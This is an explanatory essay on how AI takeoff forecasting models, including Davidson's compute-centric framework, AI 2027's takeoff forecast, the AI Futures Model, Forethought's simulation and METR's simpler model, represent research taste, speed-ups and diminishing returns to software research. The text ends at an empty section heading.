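# How AI takeoff models represent research taste and idea quality

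## How a takeoff model turns research into faster AI progress

A takeoff model forecasts, in numbers, how fast AI improves once AI systems do much of the research that improves AI. "Takeoff" is the period between AI that can take over some of this research and AI that far surpasses people at nearly every intellectual task. Forecasters' estimates of its length range from months to decades. A good part of that spread comes from uncertainty about research taste, the skill of having good ideas and picking good experiments. Nobody has measured well how much faster progress goes when researchers, human or AI, have better taste.

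Three models recur in the literature. Tom Davidson's compute-centric framework (2023) is based on the economics of growth. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) supplied the numbers behind AI 2027, a narrative scenario in which superintelligence arrives in December 2027. The *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025), by the same two forecasters and their colleagues, replaced that forecast in December 2025 and has been revised several times since. The three models differ in many details but share one basic mechanism.

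### Hardware, software and effective compute

In these models, AI progress comes from hardware and software. Hardware progress means that a developer uses more computing power, or "compute". Software progress means better algorithms and data, which produce a more capable system from the same compute. Software efficiency is how much capability a fixed amount of training compute produces. If this year's training method reaches a given level of performance with a fifth of the compute that last year's needed, software efficiency has risen fivefold.

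Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, and takeoff models use it as their main measure of how capable an AI system is. One example is *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own. The model starts with software efficiency growing by a factor of 5 a year and compute by a factor of 2.6. Effective compute therefore grows by a factor of 13 a year, so a developer who kept January's methods would need 13 times January's compute to match the models of the following January.

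Whether two AI systems have "the same level of performance" depends on how performance is measured. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this in its second-quarter update of 2026, and adds that treating training compute as a single number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught". Its website now defaults to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of benchmark scores from the research institute Epoch AI. In the project's model, each tenfold rise in effective compute adds a constant number of index points. Effective compute is best read as an accounting convention that expresses gains from chips and from ideas in one unit.

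Researchers also disagree about how much of recent progress came from ideas. Kokotajlo and Lifland use an estimate of about half. A LessWrong collection of estimates, *recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, lists 35% from Epoch's website and 5–40% from an Epoch paper on language-modelling benchmarks. Comparing the two growth rates in METR's starting figures on a logarithmic scale gives about 63%. The choice of estimate affects the speed-up calculations below.

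### The loop

AI systems do some of the research at an AI company, and that research raises software efficiency. The company can then use its compute to produce a better AI system, which does more of the research or does it better, and the cycle repeats.

Kokotajlo and Lifland focus on software because this loop runs faster than the equivalent loop through hardware. A better chip design takes a long time to reach mass production, while a company can apply a better algorithm almost at once. But a new algorithm helps only after somebody has trained a model with it. In its second-quarter update, the AI Futures Project began modeling the training run explicitly, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

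A software intelligence explosion happens when AI improves its own software at an accelerating pace without additional compute. AI improving its own software does not guarantee acceleration, because each round adds research effort but each further improvement may also be harder to find than the last. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* represents the balance between these two effects with a single parameter, *r*, and progress accelerates if and only if *r* is above 1.

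METR's model represents the feedback loop with only 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. As effective compute rises, AI can do a larger share of research tasks, and people move to the remaining ones. When half the tasks are automated, each remaining task gets twice the human labour. This labour and compute together raise software efficiency, with an exponent that makes later gains harder. In the median run, automation of AI research passes 99% in 2032.

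METR's note leaves research taste out of its model. It treats the early form of taste as continuous with the planning that coding already involves, and ignores the later, superhuman form. As the note accepts, the model therefore forecasts when AI will take over AI research, but not how fast progress will be afterwards. Takeoff could be faster if superhuman taste makes AI development orders of magnitude more efficient. So a model can forecast the start of a takeoff without representing idea quality, but may not be able to forecast its speed.

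### One experiment, from idea to result

Improving AI mostly consists of running experiments. *When Decades Become Days*, an analysis of AI 2027 on the blog Second Thoughts, describes an experiment as training a new model with some change to the process and checking whether the change helped. Researchers have more ideas than they have compute to test, and they cannot tell in advance which ones will work.

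Suppose a researcher suspects that presenting the training data in a different order would give a better model, and she picks this idea over a dozen others. She writes the code, then trains a tiny model to catch the bugs. Her team includes the idea in its next small-scale run, and Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine each team launching about one such run a week. Most of the company's compute is busy with the main training run, and other teams' experiments use the rest while her team codes. The result comes back slightly positive, and she must judge whether the gain is real and whether it would hold up in a much larger model. If she thinks so, the team tests the idea again at a larger scale. An idea that survives every round goes into the company's main training run.

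Kokotajlo and Lifland sort these activities into two groups. Research taste belongs to experiment selection, which covers thinking up ideas, ranking them and interpreting the results. Experiment implementation covers coding, running and monitoring experiments. Some activities involve both. For example, Kokotajlo and Lifland credit AI coders with stopping an experiment as soon as it has clearly worked or failed, but recognising that moment is partly a matter of interpretation.

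Coding and choosing experiments are subject to different limits. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster, but they expect a far smaller gain in research as a whole, because experiments still take time to run and people still have to discuss the results and decide what to try next. Once coding takes very little time, compute limits the pace of research. Choosing better experiments partly gets around this limit, because each one yields more progress.

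They use the same point to answer an objection based on Amdahl's law, the rule from computing that the part of a job you cannot speed up limits the speed-up of the whole. According to the objection, if implementation takes half of researchers' time and never gets faster, research can at most double in speed. They reply that an AI that chose much more valuable experiments could push progress past that limit without any speed-up in implementation. The reply is arithmetically correct, but it makes the forecast depend entirely on how much more valuable the chosen experiments could be.

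Forecasters generally expect AI to master implementation first. Kokotajlo and Lifland give two reasons: natural data on coding is plentiful, and code is easier to check than a research decision, so developers can generate practice material with reliable feedback. A program either passes its tests or fails them, but it may take months to find out whether a research direction was wise, and even then the answer is arguable. In line with this, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports a large upward revision in its author's near-term expectations for AI on big software engineering tasks that are easy to verify and need few new ideas.

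This ordering is uncertain. Kokotajlo and Lifland put 15% on the first superhuman coder already matching the best human researchers, partly because people have a poor record of guessing which skills will be hard to automate. Second Thoughts reports that Lifland has also argued that large coding projects already require fuzzy judgement, such as how to approach the project or when to abandon a line of work, and that AI trained on them will carry this judgement over to other work. In the second-quarter update, Brendan, one of the AI Futures forecasters, cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research that put the model Opus 5 level with "expert humans" in research taste on tasks with verifiable answers. The restriction to such tasks matters a lot because most research decisions don't have verifiable answers.

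### What a speed-up measures

The models represent how much AI helps as a research speed-up, which is how many times faster software progress goes with AI help than without it. Kokotajlo and Lifland call this the AI R&D progress multiplier, and the AI Futures Project now calls it "uplift".

A takeoff model can define the speed-up from AI by comparing two versions of the same leading AI company. One uses AI freely in its research. The other may use AI only in a "static role", such as the subject of an experiment or a source of synthetic training data, and never to think up, rank or implement experiments. Both may add only a little computing power, perhaps 1%, and neither may do a training run more than 1% larger than the largest before it. If the restricted company needs five weeks to make the progress the other makes in one, the speed-up is 5.

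The speed-up is measured against a company without AI at the same date, not against today's pace, and many readers miss this. Second Thoughts notes that a huge speed-up late in the AI 2027 scenario is relative to what people would manage at that point without AI, when the easy discoveries may be gone. The forecasters made a similar mistake in their earlier timelines model, which implicitly assumed that a constant speed-up of 2 would double the growth rate of software efficiency forever, as though improvements never became harder to find. The AI Futures Project corrected this in December 2025.

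The definition gives odd results in some cases. If a company fired the researchers that AI had made redundant, the speed-up would jump, because the imaginary company without AI would have no researchers left. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore set the size of the human workforce by projecting past hiring trends. The speed-up is infinite for discoveries that people could never make, a problem they acknowledge but don't fix.

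To date each milestone, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long human researchers with fixed compute would need to reach it from the previous one, then divide by a speed-up that rises as the AI improves. At a constant speed-up of 8, a stretch that would take human researchers four years takes six months.

When software progress speeds up, total AI progress speeds up by less, because the part that comes from additional compute continues at its old pace. If software supplies half of the yearly growth in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale, doubling the speed of software progress doubles that half and leaves the other unchanged, so total progress becomes 1.5 times as fast. A software speed-up of 10 gives 5.5 overall, and a speed-up of 100 gives about 50. If software supplies only 35%, the three overall figures drop to 1.35, about 4.2 and about 36.

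Kokotajlo and Lifland ran this calculation in reverse. They started from a survey in which five current and former employees of frontier AI companies estimated how much faster overall AI progress would go with a vast AI workforce. The answers averaged about 5 times, which they doubled to get a speed-up for software alone. If software accounts for half of progress, the exact figure is 9, so doubling is only slightly too high. The error is proportionally larger at the low end of the survey, where an overall speed-up of 1.5 implies a software speed-up of 2 but doubling gives 3.

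### The milestones

Forecasters describe AI progress as a series of capability levels. *Takeoff Forecast* and the *AI Futures Model* use similar names for these levels but set somewhat different requirements for them.

| Milestone | *Takeoff Forecast* (April 2025) | *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Superhuman coder: on 5% of its compute, the company can run 30 times as many AI agents as it has researchers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best coder | Automated coder: on 5% of the project's compute, AI alone gets as much coding done as the human coders would without AI |
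| Superhuman AI researcher | Does the whole job of the best human researcher, with the same 30-fold speed and numbers | Matches the top human researcher in taste on 1% of the compute, and is also an automated coder |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceeds the superhuman AI researcher by twice the gap between an automated median researcher at the company and the superhuman AI researcher | Exceeds the top human researcher by twice the gap between the median and the top |
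| Artificial superintelligence | At every cognitive task, exceeds the best professional by twice the gap between the median professional and the best | The same, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The automated coder is the easier of the two targets in the first row, so a forecast date for one doesn't apply to the other. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes the automated coder as AI good enough that the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The *AI Futures Model* also has a level just short of superintelligence, the "top-human-expert-dominating AI", which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The model's translation from research ability to general ability is, by its own description, very rough, so the last row of the table is less reliable than the others.

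The milestones divide the AI Futures Model into stages. Up to the automated coder, the main question is how fast AI takes over coding. Between the automated coder and the superhuman AI researcher, the main question is how fast AI acquires taste. After that, people no longer contribute to the research, and additional coding ability helps less and less because experiment compute is scarce. A fast takeoff then depends mostly on improvement in taste.

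A superintelligent AI researcher is defined as exceeding the best human researcher at a leading company by twice the gap between that researcher and the median one there. If the best researcher gets 3 times as much progress as the median from the same experiments, and the gap is measured on a logarithmic scale, the AI gets 9 times as much as the best researcher and 27 times as much as the median. The AI Futures Model measures the gap in standard deviations, so if the best researcher is 3 above the median, the AI is 9 above it. On a normal curve, roughly one person in nine billion billion would be that far above the median, which is why the model's description uses the image of drawing researchers from parallel Earths.

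If the 3 in that example were a 2 or a 6, the AI would get 8 or 216 times as much progress per experiment as the median researcher. Each model therefore needs a number to represent a better idea and a basis for choosing that number, whether stated or implied.

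## Models that count research workers and leave idea quality implicit

Davidson's model, the oldest of the three, has no input for idea quality. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) tracks tasks, money, chips and research effort to estimate how many years will separate AI that could automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks from AI that could automate all of them. Several later models take a similar economic approach. Their forecasts still depend on the value of better ideas, so each contains an implicit assumption about that value.

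### Tasks that AI can or cannot do

Davidson weights each task by how much people earned doing it in 2020. The full *Takeoff speeds report* divides work into the smallest subtasks, so that AI either can do one or cannot. AI counts as able to automate a task if companies could profitably use it for that task within a year of trying, and if they have enough computing power to replace everyone who does the task. For example, if people write a billion emails a day, AI has to be able to write more than a billion similarly productive ones a day.

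In Davidson's model, an AI that barely meets the standard on a task adds as much to the share of tasks automated as one that far exceeds it. The model gives no special treatment to choosing what to research. One of Davidson's examples of a task is "generating a strategy to meet a specified objective", which is weighted, like any other task, by the wages of the people who do it.

The share of tasks AI can do rises with effective compute. Davidson's best guess is that training AI able to do every cognitive task takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI able to do 20% of them, though he finds anything from 10 to 100 million times plausible. The speed at which AI crosses this gap is the sum of the growth rates of software efficiency, computation per dollar and spending on the largest training run.

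In a simple calculation where AI doesn't help with the research, effective compute roughly triples every year, so crossing the gap takes about 8 years. A fuller simulation, still without AI help, gives 12 years. When Davidson lets AI contribute to the research as it improves, the time drops to 5 years. He then runs the simulation many times with randomly drawn values for the uncertain inputs and gets a median of about 3 years, with a tenth of the runs under 0.8 years and a tenth over 12.5.

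The acceleration comes from two standard tools of growth economics. A "semi-endogenous" growth equation turns research effort into progress, with each gain making the next one harder to find. A function with constant elasticity of substitution combines the tasks into total research effort. Its main parameter sets how well plenty of one kind of work makes up for a shortage of another. As AI takes over tasks, people move to the remaining ones, which hold back the total.

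Davidson's list of assumptions covers the compute needed to train AI that can do everything, the size of the gap, the growth of human investment, the diminishing returns to research and the bottlenecks from tasks AI cannot do. A better idea could affect the model only by changing one of these, most naturally as extra research effort. He also assumes that AI improves continuously as effort rises, and that developers reach AI that can do everything by refining and scaling the current approach. He allows for sudden jumps by using his judgment to adjust his final estimates. His reasoning about superintelligence also relies on the quantity of research. He expects superintelligence less than a year after AI can do all cognitive tasks, mainly because such AI would multiply software research effort more than tenfold.

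*GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, simulates the whole economy by combining a compute-based account of AI development with a framework for automation and a semi-endogenous growth model. Investment is endogenous, meaning that the simulation determines how much people invest. The model is well suited to studying how economic growth responds to automation, but less suited to studying research taste. If a company spent the same money on better-chosen experiments, the improvement would most naturally appear as a higher return on investment, with nothing to distinguish it from other causes of high returns.

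### AI researchers of equal ability

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, begin with a toy model in which every AI researcher writes one paper a month and each paper is a fixed step of progress. Papers only reduce the compute needed to run each AI, so the same hardware can run more AIs, each as productive as before.

Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, which one AI writes in two months, and each doubling of efficiency also doubles the number of AIs. If every doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, two AIs take three months to write the next six papers, four AIs take four and a half months to write the next 18, and progress keeps slowing. If every doubling needs only one and a half times as many, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1, and the total time approaches eight months, when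 efficiency would in theory become infinite. If every doubling needs exactly twice as many, efficiency grows at a steady exponential rate.

The equivalent for real research is the parameter *r*, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, so the steady case corresponds to an *r* of 1. Eth and Davidson estimate from past trends that *r* is about 1 to 4, and they lower this to between 0.5 and 2 if hardware stops growing.

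The toy model ignores that real AI systems also get smarter. Eth and Davidson therefore count a gain in capability as one doubling of software if it raises AI's cognitive output by as much as a doubling of efficiency would. This rule is important because they think new capabilities matter much more than pure efficiency gains and are much harder to measure. For example, OpenAI made ChatGPT by modifying GPT-3.5 to hold informative conversations and adding an easy-to-use interface, and Eth and Davidson see no obvious way to measure how much progress that was.

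### Turning smarter AI into more workers

In August 2025 Davidson and Tom Houlden built this reasoning into the Forethought simulation that the previous section mentioned. It starts when a company has AI that fully automates its research. By stipulation, the company can replace each human researcher with 30 AI systems, each equally capable and thinking 30 times as fast. Compute stays constant from then on. Leaving out some scaling constants, the equations are:

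$$\dot S = R^{\lambda} S^{1-\beta} \qquad R = L^{\alpha} C^{1-\alpha} \qquad L = dS$$

*S* is the level of software, and the first equation gives its rate of improvement. *R* is research input, which combines cognitive labour *L* with experiment compute *C*. The exponent λ is below 1 because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, and β makes improvements harder to find as software advances. The third equation makes labour proportional to software. The equations don't represent idea quality separately, because smarter AIs and more AIs both appear as a larger *S*.

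To use the equations, Davidson and Houlden need to convert gains in AI capability into an equivalent increase in the number of workers. They consider a doubling of training efficiency, which lets the company train a model with twice the effective compute. That model gets more done for each unit of computing power it runs on, and the company can also run it with less computing power. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that the two effects together are worth about 1.7 doublings of the workforce, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Davidson and Houlden settle on 2, so doubling training efficiency counts as quadrupling the number of workers.

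*r* is proportional to the exchange rate. Their median *r* is 1.2, just above the threshold for acceleration. With everything else unchanged, *r* would be about 1.0 at an exchange rate of 1.7 and about 1.5 at 2.5. If a doubling of training efficiency were equivalent to only one doubling of workers, *r* would be about 0.6. The evidence on the exchange rate is therefore too imprecise to determine whether progress would accelerate.

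### An example: ideas twice as good

We can call an AI's ideas twice as good as those of the researcher it replaces if the company makes progress twice as fast with the same number of researchers and the same compute. To express this gain in workers, we need to know how much extra workers speed up progress. In the Forethought model, multiplying the number of parallel researchers by *n* multiplies the pace of software progress by *n* to the power *p*, where *p* is λ times α and has a median of 0.3. At that median, thirty times as many researchers give only 2.8 times the pace.

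With *p* at 0.3, doubling the pace takes 2 to the power 1/0.3, or about 10, times as many researchers. One AI with ideas twice as good therefore counts as about ten AIs with ordinary ideas. Forethought's range for *p* is 0.15 to 0.6, which would make that one AI equivalent to about 100 workers at the low end and about 3 at the high end.

Converting quality into a number of researchers gives strange results for much better researchers. In the previous section's example, a superintelligent AI researcher gets 27 times as much progress as the median researcher from the same experiments. That is equivalent to about 59,000 median researchers at the median *p*, and to about 240 at one end of the range of *p* and about 3.5 billion at the other.

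The same arithmetic also gives the value that Forethought implicitly places on better AI. A tenfold rise in training efficiency counts as a hundredfold increase in the workforce, which makes progress about 4 times as fast, before accounting for later gains being harder to find. That figure combines the effects of better thinking and more efficient running, and nobody has measured it directly.

### Speed-up, returns and the software ceiling

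Three parameters drive the Forethought results, and *p* has a smaller influence. The simulation draws all four at random from these ranges:

| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress from full automation | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research, *r* | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
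| Diminishing returns to parallel labour, *p* | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Forethought compared several estimates of the initial speed-up. Surveys of AI researchers imply a factor of 10, 21 or 28, depending on the question, and the growth equation gives 15. Forethought also cites the AI 2027 forecast, which estimates 5 for a superhuman coder and 417 for a superhuman AI researcher, which also matches the best human's taste. Forethought chose a cautious median of 8, partly because weaker AI may already have found the easiest improvements before the speed-up begins. It assumes the AI is as good as the average researcher it replaces, so the initial speed-up does not include any gain from exceptional taste.

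The distance to the limits sets a ceiling on software, and in the simulation *r* falls by the same amount with each doubling of software until it reaches zero at the ceiling. Eth and Davidson had argued only that *r* must eventually reach zero. To estimate the ceiling, Forethought compares AI training with human learning. A human lifetime of learning takes roughly 10^24 operations, and AI that automates research might take 10^28 to train, so AI could become about 10,000 times more efficient before it matched human learning. Allowing for uncertainty, Forethought puts the possible gain at between 100 and 1 million times.

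Forethought then adds another four to ten orders of magnitude for learning better than people do, based on guesses about the gains from better data, better learning algorithms and better coordination among AIs. One of these guesses draws on the variation in ability between people. Forethought suggests that combining the best human mutations might add more than 100 IQ points, and again converts intelligence into another quantity, in this case computation. It roughly calculates that doubling the computation in a lifetime of learning is worth 30 points, so it values the added IQ at up to a tenfold gain in efficiency.

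The total is 6 to 16 factors of ten, a figure that involves a good deal of guesswork. Forethought acknowledges that such gains would far exceed any on record. Epoch found a hundredfold gain over three years for training a GPT-2-level model, and no examples of much larger gains over any period.

With these inputs, Forethought estimates about a 60% chance that the software intelligence explosion compresses more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it compresses more than ten. For less than four months, the chances are about 40% for more than three years of progress and 10% for more than ten. A "year of progress" means a year at the recent pace of hardware and software together. Since Forethought attributes half of that pace to software, three years of progress would require six years of software gains at the recent pace.

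The feedback loop has surprisingly little effect on the one-year figures. A constant speed-up of 6 would be enough for three years of progress in one year, and a constant 20 would be enough for ten. Forethought draws the initial speed-up from between 2 and 32, with equal odds for each doubling, so it exceeds 6 about 60% of the time and 20 about 17% of the time. The simulation's results, before rounding, are 57% and 18%, because the runs that accelerate and the runs that fizzle roughly cancel out over a year. Acceleration matters more over shorter periods. A constant speed-up would give three years of progress in four months about 21% of the time, compared with 41% in the simulation. The headline odds therefore depend heavily on the initial speed-up, which is based mostly on survey answers and judgement.

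Forethought's conclusions also hold in a version where each new AI needs time to train and in another where the speed-up arrives gradually. It advises readers to trust at most one significant figure of its results. Based on a rough comparison, it gives about a 20% chance that the explosion will be faster than the median AI 2027 forecast.

Forethought has to convert workers back into quality to describe what the explosion would produce. It uses a guess from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that a million-fold rise in effective compute might give 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking 4 times as fast and significantly more capable. On that guess, 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts would become 30 million, each exceeding the top expert by about 3 times the gap between the top expert and the median one.

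### Leaving taste out on purpose

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* has no exchange rate between quality and numbers, because in it AI contributes only by freeing people for other work. Its central equation is:

$$\dot S = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta} S^{1-\beta}$$

Here *L* is human labour, *C* is compute and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ determine how much labour and compute help. At 99% automation, each remaining task gets 100 times the human labour. With α at 0.2, near the middle of METR's range, this makes research about 2.5 times as productive. The rest of the growth in the model comes from more compute and from pushing *f* still closer to 1, which it never reaches.

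An AI with excellent judgement about experiments would therefore contribute no more in the model than one that did the same tasks adequately. Thomas Kwa, who built the model, chose this because modeling taste as the AI Futures Model does would take about six more parameters, and he wanted something easier to understand and less sensitive to its assumptions. He also wanted to be conservative, but in most of his simulations research output still rises 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035.

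He gives up any way to represent progress that accelerates because taste improves. His equation produces faster-than-exponential growth in capability only if the inputs grow faster than exponentially, so it can't be used to predict whether there will be a taste-only singularity, in which better taste by itself makes each doubling of progress quicker than the last. His results do suggest that extremely powerful AI could arrive in the 2030s without superhuman taste.

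### The case for and against counting workers

The main advantage of counting workers is that records of workforce size exist, while nobody has a comparable record of taste. Researchers can estimate *r* by comparing the growth of a field's workforce with the improvement in its algorithms. The data also already reflect human taste, since the researchers who produced past gains had good and bad ideas in some proportion. If that proportion stayed stable as the field grew, the trend includes it without a separate measurement. Eth and Davidson warn, however, that average researcher quality may have changed.

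The form of the relationship also has some support from outside AI. Eth and Davidson cite transistors and solar panels, whose costs fell by a fairly steady percentage with each doubling of cumulative production over decades. They admit this evidence is indirect, because it concerns production rather than research.

The record covers a growing number of human researchers, but an intelligence explosion would also involve researchers better than any human. The AI Futures Project's forecasters, who model taste as a separate variable, object that workers are an unnatural unit for the quality of ideas. The example above supports this objection. A modest change in *p*, which describes how well people work in parallel, raises the value of one brilliant researcher from hundreds of workers to billions. It is odd for the worth of an idea to depend on how well people work in parallel. Unlike extra workers,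 better taste also eases the shortage of experiment compute.

A model that counts workers can enter a smarter AI as ten workers and get the right pace of research if that AI speeds up research by the same factor as ten ordinary ones. But to choose the number ten, a forecaster must already know how much the smarter AI speeds up research. Forecasters can't get that figure from the past trend in researcher numbers, and Davidson and Houlden had to take it from small experiments and studies of human productivity.

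## Diminishing returns and the search for better ideas

Suppose a forecaster did know how much a smarter AI speeds up research. She would still need to know how long the gain lasts, because improvements get harder to find as software advances. Most takeoff models handle this with the same growth law, and the Forethought and METR equations above are versions of it. As Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) recount in *Estimating Idea Production*, the economist Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to describe the productivity of whole economies. Applied to AI software, and leaving out a scaling constant, it reads:

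$$\dot S = S^{1-\beta} E$$

*S* is again software efficiency, and *E* is research effort. Dividing both sides by *S* gives the growth rate, $E/S^{\beta}$. More effort raises the growth rate, while higher software efficiency lowers it, and does so more steeply when β is larger. If β is zero, ideas don't get harder to find as software improves.

Better ideas increase research effort, *E*. In the AI Futures Model, research effort is taste multiplied by experiment throughput, so doubling a team's taste doubles its research effort.

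### Constant effort and growing effort

The law has an exact solution. Under constant effort, $S^{\beta}$ rises by the same amount, βE, every year, so starting from a level $S_0$:

$$S(t) = \left(S_0^{\beta} + \beta E t\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If β is 1, we can choose units so that software starts at 1 and gains 1 a year. It then grows by 100% in the first year, 50% in the second and 33% in the third. Research effort stays constant, but each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. For other values of β, each doubling takes $2^{\beta}$ times as long as the one before.

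In practice, AI companies have kept adding researchers and compute. If effort grows exponentially at a rate *n*, from a starting level $E_0$, the solution becomes:

$$S(t)^{\beta} = S_0^{\beta} + \frac{\beta E_0}{n}\left(e^{nt}-1\right)$$

Eventually the exponential term dominates, and software grows at a steady rate of *n*/β. That rate depends on how fast effort grows, not its level, so a one-off improvement in research, however large, can't raise it permanently.

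For example, suppose β is 1 and effort doubles every year. Software then also doubles every year, from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16. If the company permanently doubles its effort on top of that trend, perhaps because its researchers choose experiments twice as well, software instead goes from 1 to 3, 7, 15 and 31. It triples in the first year, but then grows 2.33-fold, 2.14-fold and 2.07-fold, soon returning to roughly doubling each year. The lasting effect is a head start of about one year. For any positive β, the head start approaches the time that effort takes to double anyway.

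### The correction to the AI 2027 timelines model

The timelines model behind AI 2027 left out this fading. In that model, a constant speed-up raised the growth rate permanently, which happens under the growth law only if β is zero. The AI Futures Project has said it did not realise it was making this assumption.

The error matters most over long periods. If a milestone is five years away without AI help and effort doubles every year, a permanent twofold speed-up cuts the wait to two and a half years under the mistaken assumption. Under the growth law, the wait is just over four years.

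With every input at its median, the old model forecast a superhuman coder in January 2027, and its replacement forecasts one in December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of those five years to AI giving less help before coding is fully automated. Those two years reflect both the correction for diminishing returns and lower estimates of the speed-up from early AI systems, which the old model overstated partly because of a bug. The project gives no separate figure for diminishing returns. It attributes about one year each to revised parameters, to slower projected growth in compute and staff, and to treating experiment compute as an input to research, which the old model did not do.

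Three months later, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast for the automated coder, an easier milestone, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

### Why r = 1 is the threshold

Under the growth law, $S^{\beta}$ rises in proportion to cumulative research effort. Once *S* is far above its starting level, it is proportional to cumulative effort raised to the power 1/β, so each doubling of cumulative effort doubles software 1/β times. The value 1/β is called *r*, the returns to software research. A β of 0.5 gives an *r* of 2, and a β of 2 gives an *r* of 0.5.

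If the available input is a count of researchers, effort is that count raised to the power λ, which adjusts for duplicated work. In that case, *r* is λ/β.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of compute. If doubling software efficiency lets the company run twice as many equally good AI researchers, the number of researchers is proportional to *S*, and effort is proportional to $S^{\lambda}$. The growth rate is effort divided by $S^{\beta}$, so it is proportional to $S^{\lambda-\beta}$. It rises as software improves if λ > β, or equivalently if *r* > 1.

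The value of *r* determines whether progress accelerates, but how sharply it accelerates also depends on λ, the exponent on labour. Each doubling of software takes $2^{\lambda(1/r-1)}$ times as long as the last. According to the AI Futures Project, the AI 2027 takeoff forecast used an *r* of 2.77 at one point and 1.56 at another. If λ is 1, each doubling then takes 64% or 78% as long as the last. In Forethought's simulation, λ has a median of only 0.3. With that λ, each doubling takes 88% as long as the last even if *r* is 2.77, and 97% as long if *r* is 1.2, Forethought's own median.

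Researchers can't easily use past trends to estimate λ and β separately. *Estimating Idea Production* shows that when inputs and software both grow at steady exponential rates, the data determine only the ratio λ/β. A forecaster could therefore know *r* well and still have to guess how sudden a takeoff would be.

### Research as a search through possible ideas

The growth law describes research getting harder without explaining why. The economist Samuel Kortum proposed an explanation in 1997. In his model, each unit of research effort draws one technique at random from a fixed distribution of possible techniques, and people use the best one found so far. As the best technique improves, new draws become less likely to beat it.

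If each new technique is a random draw, how often one improves on the best so far depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how common extremely good techniques are. Suppose the chance that a draw exceeds a level *x* is $x^{-\theta}$, a Pareto tail, where a larger θ means a thinner tail. If the best technique so far has efficiency *S*, a new draw beats it with probability $S^{-\theta}$. When a draw succeeds, the average logarithmic gain is 1/θ, whatever the value of *S*. Multiplying the number of draws per unit time, *E*, by the chance of success and the average gain gives an expected growth rate of $E S^{-\theta}/\theta$. Apart from the constant factor 1/θ, this is the growth law with β equal to θ.

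Ten times as many draws typically give a best technique 100 times as good when θ is 0.5, 10 times as good when θ is 1, and only about twice as good when θ is 3. An exponential distribution has a thinner tail than any Pareto distribution. If the quality of techniques follows one, the best of a thousand draws is roughly 7 times as good as the average draw, and the best of a million roughly 14 times. Exponentially growing research would then produce only linear progress, and no constant β would describe that relationship. If there is a best possible technique, the search eventually stops producing improvements, much like the software ceiling in Forethought's simulation.

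In the simplest version of this model, *r* is 1/θ, so progress accelerates on fixed compute only if θ is below 1. A Pareto distribution with θ below 1 has an infinite average. The quality of real techniques can't follow such a distribution without limit, although it could approximate one over a long range. So an *r* above 1 is a strong claim about how many very good ideas remain to be found. Kortum's model fits AI imperfectly, however, because AI companies combine improvements rather than replacing one complete technique with another. For example, a better training algorithm and better data can both improve the same AI model.

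Taste can be interpreted in two ways in this model. A researcher with good taste might avoid draws that would have failed, and so find twice as many improvements in the same number of experiments. That doubles *E* and leaves β unchanged, so her company gets a head start that doesn't grow. Or she might search in a region where excellent ideas are more common, which would make the tail thicker, lower β and raise growth for as long as the region lasted. A taste multiplier on research effort can represent the first kind of taste but not the second.

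### Three causes behind one exponent

Research can slow down because fewer good ideas are left, because each success brings a smaller gain, or because testing an idea takes more effort. The growth law combines these causes into one number, β. Suppose that as software improves, the chance that a test succeeds falls as $S^{-a}$, the size of a typical gain falls as $S^{-b}$, and the number of tests per unit of effort falls as $S^{-c}$. Their product falls as $S^{-(a+b+c)}$, so β is *a* + *b* + *c*. In Kortum's model with a Pareto tail, only the chance of success falls, so *b* and *c* are zero.

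The distinction matters because the causes can change separately. If *a* is 0.4, *b* is 0.1 and *c* is 0.3, then β is 0.8 and *r* is 1.25, just above the threshold. If the resources needed for tests rose twice as steeply, *c* would be 0.6, β would be 1.1 and *r* would be about 0.9. Better taste would also help more with some causes than with others. A researcher with excellent judgement can find the few good ideas remaining, but she can't make a small gain larger, and she can reduce the resources needed for tests only by designing more efficient ones.

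The compute needed for each test might follow a different trend during a takeoff than it has so far. Forethought points out that the most important experiments use about as much compute as training a leading model. As companies bought more compute, they also trained larger models, so they couldn't run many more of these experiments. If compute stopped growing, the largest training runs would presumably stop growing too, and full-scale tests would no longer need more and more compute. But researchers would also lose the easy discoveries that come with each new scale of hardware, where nobody has tried to develop algorithms before. A β estimated from the past decade includes both effects.

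### Estimates of the returns to research

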